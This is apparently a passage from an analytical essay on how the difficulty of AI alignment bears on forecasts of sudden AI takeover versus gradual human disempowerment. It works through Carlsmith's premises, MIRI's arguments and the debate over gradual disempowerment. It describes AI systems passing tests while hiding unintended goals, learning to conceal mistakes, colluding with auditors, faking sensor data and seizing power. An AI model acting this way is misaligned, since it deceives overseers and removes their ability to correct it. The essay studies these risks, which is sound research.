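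Published measurements of the tax are often much narrower. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after training to handle malicious prompts safely. A tax of zero on this measure would be good for users but wouldn't show that anyone can align a superhuman system. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that studies of the tax measure different aspects of the trade-off, and that together they don't justify assuming a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

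*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines difficulty more carefully. Its "alignment burden" is the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model of a given capability up to a given safety target. The resource could be labour, money, time or performance. Anyone who calls alignment hard could likewise state which resource, method, capability level and safety target they mean.

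### Which systems, and aligned to what?

How hard alignment is depends greatly on how capable the system is. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that aligning superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but that people have the much easier task of building a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest. Someone who agrees with this could still call alignment hard because they have superintelligence in mind.

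People also disagree about what would count as solving the problem. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith requires that people build superintelligent AI agents, become able to use the agents' main abilities safely, and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, all without a "loss of control". He uses that term for AI systems becoming the dominant actors on the planet by seeking power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended.

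This definition doesn't require that people can safely build ever more capable systems, that safe systems can compete with those of reckless developers, or that people stay safe permanently. It also doesn't require what Carlsmith calls complete alignment, in which AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection.

Carlsmith doesn't count voluntary transfers of power to AI as a loss of control. If people gradually hand over the economy and the state, and the AI systems never seek power against anyone's intentions, the outcome may be terrible, but alignment hasn't failed in his sense. He thinks discussions of alignment have too often mixed up two questions: how to stop AI from seeking power in unintended ways, and how to make sure things go well when AI has power. If "hard" refers only to the first question, the difficulty of alignment is directly relevant to takeover,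 but linking it to erosion takes a separate argument.

The answer also depends on whose wishes the AI is supposed to follow. Suppose a company sells an AI adviser to a government minister. The company wants the minister to keep paying for it, the minister wants to stay in office, and the public would want the adviser to refuse to help postpone an election. The adviser could be aligned with any one of them and misaligned with the other two.

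*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who introduced the idea, replied that the debate needed a clearer account of what "misalignment" and "solving alignment" mean. He thinks the erosion of human control doesn't depend on misalignment if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but he agrees that it does if an aligned system is one that carries out humanity's considered wishes. Mowshowitz similarly expects gradual disempowerment even if people solve alignment "to a given user and developer".

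The more ambitious meaning covers both scenarios, since AI that did what humanity would want after careful thought would presumably neither seize power nor let people lose it against their considered wishes. But almost anyone would call this kind of alignment hard. A forecaster who is already 98 per cent sure that it is hard can hardly become more confident, so a change in that belief can't explain a large rise in either estimate. There is more doubt about whether it is hard to align a system with the intentions of the people responsible for it, but Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether this kind of alignment would do much to prevent gradual loss of control.

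### Aligned AI and aligned institutions

The word "alignment" causes further trouble when people apply it to institutions. Kulveit and his co-authors also describe economies and states as aligned or misaligned with human interests. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI and institutions together. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026), summarising this approach, states that an AI system may behave as intended and still harm society because the business using it has harmful aims, and gives Facebook's recommendation algorithms as one example.

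Using the word this way is fine, but it can hide a shift from one problem to another. Someone might argue that because alignment is hard, a fast takeoff would end in AI takeover and a slow one in gradual loss of human control. If the first conclusion depends on how hard it is to control an AI system's goals, and the second on how hard it is to make companies and governments serve people who no longer work for them, then "alignment is hard" refers to two different causes.

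In the running example, suppose that takeover depends on whether AI is hard to align, that erosion depends on whether institutions are hard to align, and that the forecaster initially gives each a 30 per cent chance of being hard to align. The discouraging research concerns only AI, and raises the forecaster's confidence that AI is hard to align to 70 per cent. If the two kinds of difficulty are independent, the conditional danger of a fast takeoff rises from 25 to 45 per cent, as before, but that of a slow takeoff stays at 22.5 per cent.

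The two kinds of difficulty could also be related, for example because institutions come to rely on AI for their decisions. Suppose institutions have a 50 per cent chance of being hard to align if AI is hard to align, and about a 21 per cent chance if it isn't, so that the overall chance is still 30 per cent. If the research is evidence about institutions only through what it shows about AI, it raises the forecaster's confidence that institutions are hard to align from 30 to about 41 per cent. The conditional danger of a slow takeoff then rises from 22.5 to about 25.4 per cent, instead of the 32.5 per cent in the original example. The forecaster should still raise both estimates, but treating the two kinds of difficulty as one would overstate the rise for a slow takeoff by a factor of more than three.

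### Testing the definition

From here on, "alignment is hard" refers only to AI. It means that it takes a great deal of work, time or lost performance to get AI capable of running a company or a ministry to reliably do what the people responsible for it intend, even when they can't check what it does. Where it matters which of the three is required, a forecaster has to specify it.

Forecasters can check whether they are using one meaning throughout by writing down a single observation that would convince them alignment is easy. They can then ask whether that observation would change their conditional estimates of both dangers, and why.

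Many natural candidates fail this test:

- **"There has been no AI disaster by 2050."** This brings back the circular definition, and it could also be true because people never built very capable AI.
- **"Guards stop every AI system that tries to escape from a laboratory."** This makes takeover less likely, but the systems might still have goals of their own. It also reveals little about AI that companies have deliberately put in charge.
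- **"Parliaments still overrule their AI advisers after twenty years."** This is good news about erosion, but it may reflect strong institutions rather than easy alignment.

Hubinger's account suggests a better candidate. He worries most that developers will train AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, that reward it for gathering resources and power. In late 2025, he thought developers had barely begun to do this. Suppose they do it for years, and the resulting systems still give up money and control whenever their owners ask, even when the systems have good reason to think nobody would notice a refusal. Suppose also that getting this behavior takes little extra work and barely reduces performance.

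After a fast takeoff, such systems would be less likely to seize control from their makers. After a slow one, the owners of a company run by AI could still change its direction, and a minister could still get an honest answer about what the ministry's systems were doing. The observation is therefore relevant to both dangers, although owners and ministers who can overrule their AI may choose not to.

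## How alignment difficulty leads to takeover

In the running example, a fast takeoff ends in takeover 60 per cent of the time if alignment is hard and 10 per cent of the time if it is easy. Difficulty alone can't produce that gap, because an AI system with the wrong goals still has to get past its developers' tests, acquire the means to seize power, and keep people from stopping it once they notice.

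| Step | What alignment difficulty adds | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Training produces goals nobody intended** | A great deal: the harder alignment is, the more often training goes wrong | Whether the system pursues long-term goals at all |
| **The system behaves well while people watch, and they deploy it** | Bad goals are harder to find and remove | How well the system recognises tests, and how much pressure developers are under |
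| **It gains the means to seize power** | Very little | The system's abilities and everyone else's defences |
| **People don't correct it in time** | Repairs take longer and quick fixes fail | Early warnings, takeoff speed and competent institutions |

### From training to takeover

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, describes two ways training can go wrong. In specification gaming, a system does what its designers rewarded instead of what they wanted. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because this earned the most points. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from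 it afterwards. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, only a few debatable examples of goal misgeneralisation, and, as of 2023, no public case of an AI system seeking power because its goals were misaligned.

Unintended goals are most dangerous when power would help an AI achieve them. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that power usually would help, using the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish captures its opponent's pieces because this helps it win, not because it hates them. A system with almost any long-term goal has similar reasons to acquire money and computers, and to stop people from switching it off.

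The argument is weaker for systems whose goals don't extend beyond their current task. Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build a capable system that wouldn't seek power no matter the circumstances. But it may be much easier to build one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it encounters, for example because its developers have limited its abilities.

Testing should catch many bad systems, but it can also select for systems that pass tests. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to keep simulated organisms from replicating too fast. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment. When he randomised the test conditions, they evolved to replicate quickly only some of the time, so some slipped through.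 These organisms couldn't plan, but an advanced AI system might understand exactly what its developers were looking for.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes the same problem in AI training. Suppose a system breaks a server and its developers penalise it. The penalty could teach the system to leave servers alone, or to make sure nobody finds out next time. Either behaviour would avoid another penalty, and Christiano doesn't know which one training would produce.

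Even if developers can't make AI safe, they don't have to use it. As Carlsmith points out, if engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. A takeover therefore usually requires a misaligned system that looks good enough to deploy. Competition can lower that standard, because a company that deploys a risky system keeps the profit while everybody shares the danger.

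Whether a deployed system can seize power depends mostly on how capable it is and how well its targets are defended. It might break into other computers, earn or steal money, hire people, or take over automated factories and weapons, but its targets' defences would include other AI. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), expects a sufficiently intelligent system to be able to design tiny machines that spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. Carlsmith answers that without such technology, or unlimited hacking ability, it is harder to explain how a sudden takeover would happen.

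Christiano describes how AI could take over without such a weapon. He imagines a world in which AI already runs warehouses, data centres and law enforcement, and does most of the monitoring of other AI. He thinks that if all these systems tried to take over, they would probably succeed. He says this is true even in his optimistic futures, where the systems wouldn't try. If he is right, progress in AI will provide the means to seize power whether alignment is hard or easy, and much of the outcome will depend on how hard it is to build systems that wouldn't try.

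People might still correct the problem after smaller failures, which Carlsmith calls warning shots. He thinks relying on them would be too optimistic. Penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect, and more capable systems will make fewer visible mistakes, whether or not they are better aligned. Soares expects governments to waste any warning, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith finds part of this persuasive, but notes that disasters much smaller than the pandemic, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. Difficulty and speed both matter here, because a warning six weeks before takeover is of little use if a real repair takes three years.

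### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In the table below, the first column of numbers is his, and the other two show the effect of changing some of them.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate | Alignment premise doubled | Next two premises raised as well |
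|---|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 80% |
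| AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 10%** | **about 19%** |

The third premise is about alignment difficulty. Since the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, doubling its probability from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the overall probability, provided nothing else changes.

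The two later premises already assume that alignment is much harder than misalignment, so greater confidence in that assumption is not by itself a reason to raise their probabilities. But "much harder" could mean five more years of work or a problem that nobody can solve. Evidence for the premise may also make the worse versions of it more likely, and in those versions quick fixes fail more often and people are less likely to regain control. If the later premises rise to 80 and 60 per cent as a result, the overall probability almost quadruples.

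Soares thinks Carlsmith underestimated how strongly the premises are connected. He argues that if the early ones come true, some underlying cause has probably made the later ones more likely too. He also worries that dividing an argument into many steps lowers the final estimate, because someone who cautiously gives each step 50 per cent gets 12.5 per cent with three steps and below 2 per cent with six. His own rough estimate was 77 per cent using three premises and 69 per cent using six.

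In his replies, Carlsmith said he was considering a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment. But he thought that how easy alignment is and how well civilisation responds are mostly unrelated. This limits how much difficulty can raise the probability of the later premises, because a harder alignment problem is harder to fix but doesn't make governments less competent.

The effect is smaller with Carlsmith's numbers than in the running example. His estimates give a takeover probability of 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26 if AI of this kind is feasible, there are strong incentives to build it, and alignment is hard. If the forecaster in the running example uses 0.26 instead of 0.6 for a fast takeoff with hard alignment, going from 30 to 70 per cent confidence in "hard" raises the conditional danger from about 15 to 21 per cent, compared with 25 to 45 per cent before. The figure for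 fast takeoffs is probably higher than 0.26, because Carlsmith's estimate covers takeoffs of every speed and he thought people had a better chance of containing the damage in slow ones.

His total also varied widely, from about 1 per cent with low guesses for the premises to about 40 per cent with high ones. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but the note announcing this gives only the new total, so it isn't evidence that he had come to think alignment was twice as hard.

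### MIRI's case for near certainty

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. It follows the same chain of argument, with little doubt about any step. It argues that AI has to keep pursuing a target despite obstacles to complete long projects. Current training can reward good behaviour, but it can't reliably give a system the goal behind that behaviour. Natural selection, for example, rewarded reproduction but left people with a taste for sweet food, which served them well before junk food existed. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reasons to get rid of humans, and it could succeed because it would be at least as formidable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than anybody else.

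MIRI also argues that developers get only one attempt. A system that can't take over may behave well because it can't, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a system that can would behave. Similarly, giving people power in a board game while they know someone is watching won't show whether they would abuse real power.

If this is right, takeoff speed makes little difference. Soares thinks that AI's contribution to AI research might decide whether the final phase lasts three months or three years, but that survival depends much more on how well prepared people are when it begins. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect, even though earlier space missions give them useful experience.

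Clara Collier, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argued that slow, continuous progress would give people more than one attempt to align AI. Harms replied that failures with weaker systems are practice on an easier problem, and that the book's scenario deliberately uses AI that can't improve itself much. Collier withdrew some of her wording but still thinks the scenario makes sense only if the first human-level AI is radically different from the systems before it.

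Harms is right that slow progress doesn't remove the first real test. But people's chances of passing it depend on how closely the systems they have practised on resemble the dangerous one, and he considers this hard to predict. If the resemblance is close, ten years of practice should help far more than six weeks. Takeoff speed matters unless even ten years would not be enough.

MIRI does believe this, since it says that solving alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. Soares reaches near certainty from a weaker assumption. He expects alignment to be too hard to solve in the time between one team having a dangerous system and somebody deploying one, though not harder than anything people have ever done, and he expects people to use that time badly. His conclusion therefore depends on a short deadline and incompetent institutions as well as on difficulty. He would give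 humanity much better odds if such AI arrived after 2070, so time to prepare matters to him even though the length of the takeoff mostly doesn't.

### Could AI do the hardest part?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that AI takeover is plausible but not nearly certain. The post describes two ways people could avoid aligning a superintelligence themselves. The first resembles Leike's plan to leave the rest of alignment research to trustworthy AIs. People would build a system they could trust even with unlimited power, then run 10,000 copies of it at ten times human speed. Alternatively, they might start with an AI that they trust only with research tasks that take an expert a year. That AI would build a successor they could trust with two-year tasks, and so on. In both cases, each generation of AI would only have to align a slightly more capable one.

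The post suggests that a system that can manage only one-year tasks could still supervise a successor that does two-year tasks. Many copies of the system could check the successor's work together. They could also train it on questions they already have the answers to, such as forecasts of past events.

The post argues that this might work because instruction-following already generalises well. Models trained to follow instructions when answering questions in English also follow them in other languages and in programming. The post also argues that the comparison with evolution can instead support optimism, since most people still want children even though they use contraception, which natural selection never rewarded.

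Commenters object that the plan is circular, because somebody must first build a trustworthy researcher. One points out that developers can check whether a model altered the tests to cheat on a programming task, but have no comparable way to check whether a proposed alignment method works or merely helps a system escape oversight. Small risks also add up. If alignment has an independent 98 per cent chance of surviving each step, it has a 67 per cent chance of surviving twenty steps and a 36 per cent chance of surviving fifty.

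The post's author replies that a system trained on one-year research tasks would do similar tasks afterwards, so its good behaviour wouldn't have to generalise far. The exception is a system that schemes against its developers from the start. The author finds either outcome plausible, and the disagreement continues even though current models have acted covertly in tests.

These objections make the plan look risky, but a realistic chance of success is enough to refute the claim that takeover is nearly certain. Neither MIRI nor the commenters convincingly rule out that chance. The post likewise claims only that MIRI's arguments are compatible with a takeover probability anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent.

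The plan also makes takeoff speed important again, because each generation of AI systems needs time to build and check the next, and a six-week takeoff might end before the second generation was ready. The author suggests that a year of automated research might be worth more than ten years of human work, and that AI systems could help arrange a short pause to allow time for it.

### Saturation

If disaster is already almost certain when alignment is moderately hard, making alignment harder can't add much danger. Soares, for example, gave 85 per cent to the relevant AI arriving by 2070, 95 per cent to alignment being comparatively difficult, and 95 per cent to catastrophe if both are true. Certainty that alignment is difficult would raise his overall probability of catastrophe only from 77 to 81 per cent, whereas certainty that the AI will arrive by then would raise it to 90.

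Even with saturation, difficulty still matters to some forecasters. Suppose the forecaster in the running example thinks that, if alignment is at least moderately hard, a fast takeoff would end in takeover 95 per cent of the time instead of 60. Going from 30 to 70 per cent confidence that alignment is that hard then raises the conditional danger from about 36 to 70 per cent, a much bigger rise than before. Only a forecaster who is already sure that alignment is at least moderately hard has almost no room to raise the estimate further.

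If hard alignment leads to takeover at almost any takeoff speed, as MIRI argues, takeover will usually happen before erosion can. Suppose it does so in 90 per cent of slow takeoffs with hard alignment, instead of the 30 per cent in the earlier calculation. Going from 30 to 70 per cent confidence that alignment is hard then lowers the probability of erosion after a slow takeoff from about 11 to 7 per cent. Someone who fully accepts MIRI's argument should therefore treat evidence that alignment is hard as making takeover more likely at every speed and erosion less likely.

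## Whether alignment difficulty leads to gradual loss of control

In the running example, a slow takeoff ends in gradual loss of control 40 per cent of the time if alignment is hard and 15 per cent of the time if it is easy. Researchers disagree about this gap more than about any other number in the example. Some think people would gradually lose control only if their AI systems were pursuing the wrong things. Others think it could happen even if every system did what its owner asked. If so, easier alignment would reduce the danger only slightly, or might even increase it.

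### Misaligned AI and measurable goals

Christiano gives the most direct argument for a large gap. In *What failure looks like*, he traces both a slow disaster and a sudden one to the same unsolved problem of how to build AI that tries to do what its operators intend.

Gradual loss of control happens because trial and error works only on goals that people can measure. A campaigner can test a hundred messages and keep the one that wins the most votes, but can't test in the same way whether a message helped voters work out what kind of society they want. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources. AI would make people far better at reaching the measurable goals. An automated police force might at first reduce complaints by preventing crimes, and later by suppressing complaints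 and hiding its own failures.

People would notice some of this and improve the measures. But as the economy became more complicated, they would need AI to design the improvements, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Investors would still own companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was changing the world. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, mostly badly directed, and expects any country that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily.

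A sudden takeover would come from AI systems that seek influence and perform well in training because doing so helps them gain it. They would make themselves useful until a war or a cyberattack left society too weak to recover from many of them failing at once. If this happens early enough, it prevents the gradual loss of control.

Alignment difficulty matters for both sudden takeover and gradual loss of control, but in somewhat different ways. A method that detects systems with hidden goals would do little about a system that pursues a bad measure without deception, so progress on one problem can leave the other unsolved.

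In a later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano describes how people might lose control while trying hard to keep it. AI runs factories, investment funds and drone fleets that nobody understands, so people judge them by results. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications falsely show that the city is safe. Engineers fix each problem by adding cameras, auditing the auditors and penalising any fraud discovered later. The fixes work, but they train AI to make sure nobody reports a problem. In the end, the systems seize the sensors and data centres, feed them false images of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

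This story could count as either takeover or erosion. Halfway through, people can still shut everything down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Near the end, people can only find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons by asking another AI. A forecaster who thinks recovery is impossible by then should count the story as erosion, even though it ends with a seizure of power.

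Christiano wrote the story so that alignment is somewhat harder and society more competent than he expects, and he has confirmed that every machine in it is misaligned. The story therefore supports a high probability of gradual loss of control if alignment is hard, but it isn't evidence that alignment is hard. He also thinks it would be significantly less scary with a much slower takeoff, because people would have time to solve these problems. In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to runaway progress in about three years, and he thinks the real transition could take anywhere from three to thirty. This route deserves less weight if takeoff is expected to last thirty years.

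### Obedient AI and institutions that no longer need people

In 2025 Kulveit, the computer scientists David Krueger and David Duvenaud, and three co-authors argued that people could lose control without any AI seeking power, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
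2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where an institution already profits from harming people, AI will help it to do so more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion.
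6. If this goes far enough, humanity permanently loses its influence, and might die out.

The second claim supports most of the others. A government funded by income tax needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and willing to work, whereas one funded by taxes from AI companies doesn't. Duvenaud grants that bureaucracies and corporations could already disempower people before AI, but he says they needed to keep some humans happy and healthy enough to run them, which gave those humans bargaining power.

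Culture has faced a similar limit. A movement that persuaded its members to stop working or eating would soon die out, but if AI does the work and spreads the ideas, such a movement could keep growing. Gradual loss of control could also start before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams are more efficient, but their work expresses values that their human members wouldn't have expressed alone, more and more of the economy and culture will move away from human values while people are still nominally doing the work.

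The AI researcher Andrew Critch had made a related argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He imagines software that automates management. Companies that use it outcompete the rest, trade mostly with one another, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from humans. The web sells people cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that it has harmed them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The machines gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen.

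Critch then changes the details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate instead of being left behind, but the ending is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever people or machines carry out each step. Similarly, a group of friends walking to a restaurant will still get there if one of them stops to look in a shop window or someone else takes the lead. Critch thinks such processes can arise in both slow and fast takeoffs, and that aligning individual AI systems may not stop them.

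However, the companies in Critch's story aren't run by aligned AI. Their real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, shaped by training on what was productive, and even their directors can't tell whether the companies serve people or just appease them. Christiano asked where in the story an aligned company, just as automated and efficient and trading in the same network, would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Critch considers both weaker competition and AI with strong preferences against human extinction to be valuable remedies. His story gives good reason to think that competition makes misalignment worse, but less reason to think that alignment wouldn't help.

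### Would the people at the top lose control too?

If AI is aligned, Davidson expects power to become concentrated instead of human control eroding, and his argument starts with the economy. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that most people would stop earning wages, but not that humans as a whole would lose control of the economy. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human by default. If AI systems earn wages, competition between them might push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, because they are easily copied, and governments could tax whatever was left. A small group of humans would then likely own nearly everything.

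Davidson finds it hard to see how that group would then lose power. A few dozen people would run the leading states and AI companies, and if alignment were solved, they could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser whether they were heading for disaster. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

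The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised much the same objection in comments on the original argument, and Duvenaud acknowledged that he and his co-authors hadn't directly addressed it. Greenblatt relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that an aligned AI could do for its owner whatever an equally capable unaligned AI could do to gain influence. People who start with most of the world's resources can therefore expect to keep about the same share, even if they aren't generous and don't cooperate. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power, and Greenblatt expects them to vote against arrangements that would take it away.

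Losing jobs is compatible with this. One commenter compared a company that spends $5,000 a month on a human worker and another $5,000 on five AI workers with a company that spends $10,000 on ten AI workers, and argued that investors would choose the second. Greenblatt didn't deny it, but replied that what matters is who gets to spend the profits. He estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1 per cent of the world's present output, so a few rich owners could cheaply keep the rest of humanity alive. He admitted that most people shouldn't find this reassuring.

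The sceptics' optimism depends on AI being honest. Another commenter, who also expected power concentration rather than complete disempowerment, listed three conditions for this: AI doesn't tell egregious lies or tamper with measurements, it doesn't get strong property rights before people are confident that it is aligned, and there is no world war. The commenter roughly guessed that AI able to replace humans had a 20 per cent chance of scheming against them and, if it didn't, a 10 per cent chance of still lying egregiously. Together these give about a 28 per cent chance that the first condition fails. The commenter thought all three conditions would be hard to restore once lost, because of the feedback loops that Kulveit and his co-authors describe. So even for people who reject the argument that aligned AI would erode human control, harder alignment can make erosion more likely by making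 AI advice less trustworthy.

### Competition, bad bargains and self-serving institutions

Krueger answers that leaders wouldn't have time to take advice. If AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for its directors to think will lose to one that doesn't. This is a good reply to the idea that humans will approve each decision, but it is less effective against Greenblatt, who is happy for an aligned AI to make all the decisions as long as it acts on its owner's behalf.

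Krueger also argues that leaders could give up power knowingly. A leader might, for example, agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI take over their domain. Each leader who accepted such a bargain would put pressure on the rest, because those who refused might lose power before their patience mattered. Davidson doubts that this would happen if AI were aligned, since the leader could instead hand over to an AI that represented their interests. He also thinks a few dozen leaders who deal with each other repeatedly, with AI to help them, should be able to agree on limits to competition. Krueger points out that even when everyone would gain from an agreement, there may be no obviously right way to divide the gains.

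Duvenaud is less certain. He says that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. He thinks the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. In an arms race, for example, brilliant AI diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might race to make threats they couldn't take back.

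Duvenaud also compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the humans sincerely represent the monkeys, but others pursue only growth and security, and become richer. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, though, the monkeys' representatives should have been able to invest as well as anyone else. Duvenaud assumes that they couldn't always take part in creating wealth as fully as the independent humans, which amounts to a tax on representing monkeys.

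Kulveit questions whether leaders really control their institutions even today. He thinks a chief executive or prime minister is often more like a servant of the organisation, rewarded with status and money. A government's AI might therefore serve the state rather than any person in it, and officials would then end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it served the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and the public to fight. In reply to Davidson, he gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had a real say in collecting customs and could spend the money, but now the work is only done in the king's name.

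Duvenaud makes a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

A commenter on Davidson's post replied that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. On this view, later kings gave way peacefully because they had seen what happened to earlier ones, and the AI equivalent would be a few violent takeovers followed by surrenders. That would move much of the probability from gradual erosion to takeover. Still, the aristocrats are a better example for Duvenaud than the kings, since people can lose their relative position without anyone overthrowing them.

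Truthful advice may not help leaders who don't want it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them wise. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have advised against them, but he imposed them in Venezuela anyway. Davidson finds this more convincing as a reason the future could be much worse than as a reason everybody could die, because people have stronger reasons to listen to a warning about their own deaths.

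### The two-team model

Krueger reduces the disagreement to a contest between two teams, each made up of humans and AI, with the humans initially in charge. Team A's humans tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's humans ask for the same thing, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. The team that is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that team A will survive and that its humans will no longer be in power.

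Greenblatt thinks the model is reasonable but changes some of it. He replaces the weekly contest with one race between two AI companies, in which Company B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind Company A to three months ahead. Company A only wants AI descended from its own systems to have power. Company B's humans want as much expected power as possible for themselves.

If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does and still defer to its humans on how to use the resources in the long run. Keeping those humans alive takes almost no resources, so B wins nearly half the time.

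If alignment isn't solved, Greenblatt supposes that B stops for a month to work on it and has a 50 per cent chance of success. B now comes first only if it started more than a month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range:

P(B wins and its humans keep control) = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

The unsolved problem therefore cuts B's chances to about a third of what they were. Half of that reduction, in percentage points, comes from B losing the race more often, and half from B winning it with AI that turns out to be misaligned.

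Alignment difficulty has a large effect, but Greenblatt doesn't think it belongs under gradual disempowerment. Humans lose control because company B fails to align its AI, or because company A's humans never cared about keeping control. If the winning AI then seizes power, a forecaster should add the extra probability to takeover rather than to gradual disempowerment. The model also assumes that A's humans don't mind losing control. If they did, the two companies could in principle agree to pause together for a month.

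### Paying the alignment tax once or for ever

Greenblatt suspects that he and Krueger disagree mainly about the alignment tax. He thinks a one-time tax might be enough, whereas Krueger expects it to recur. In the race, if B needs another month's delay for each new generation of AI and its work always succeeds, B comes first a third of the time with one generation, a sixth with two, and never with three, because its lead can't exceed three months.

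The difference also matters when both teams survive. As an invented example, suppose they start with equal resources and team A's grow by 30 per cent a year. In one case, team B starts a month late and then grows at the same rate. In the other, it starts on time but grows by only 27 per cent a year, because supervising its AI reduces its growth rate by a tenth.

| Team B's share of the two teams' resources | One month's delay, paid once | A tenth of growth, paid every year |
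|---|---|---|
| **After 10 years** | 49.5% | 44% |
| **After 50 years** | 49.5% | 24% |
| **After 100 years** | 49.5% | 9% |
| **After 200 years** | 49.5% | 1% |

Team B becomes richer in absolute terms in both cases, so its humans needn't starve. But if the tax recurs every year, they eventually have almost no influence over what happens to the world, even though nobody attacked them and their own AI stayed loyal. Alignment difficulty clearly causes erosion here, but so slowly that a ten-year takeoff would end before team B had lost much. For people to lose control, the tax would have to be far larger than in this example or continue long after the takeoff.

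The argument that humans need to solve alignment only once depends on each generation of AI aligning the next, as in plans for automated alignment research. Davidson imagines millions of AI researchers thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans during the years when humans are supposedly losing control. If these AIs are aligned enough to make progress on alignment, their successors should be better aligned. If they are misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger is takeover. Gradual loss of control would require AI to stay between these two levels of alignment, which he thinks may not be stable.

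Davidson also presents the strongest case he can against his own view. Alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complicated, so that even millions of researchers couldn't solve it. In his scenario, about twenty leading companies compete, and people prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. To keep up, everyone has to use AI systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value they create to the systems' own purposes and return the rest to their owners. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and the few who object have little influence. Davidson found the scenario coherent but thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely.

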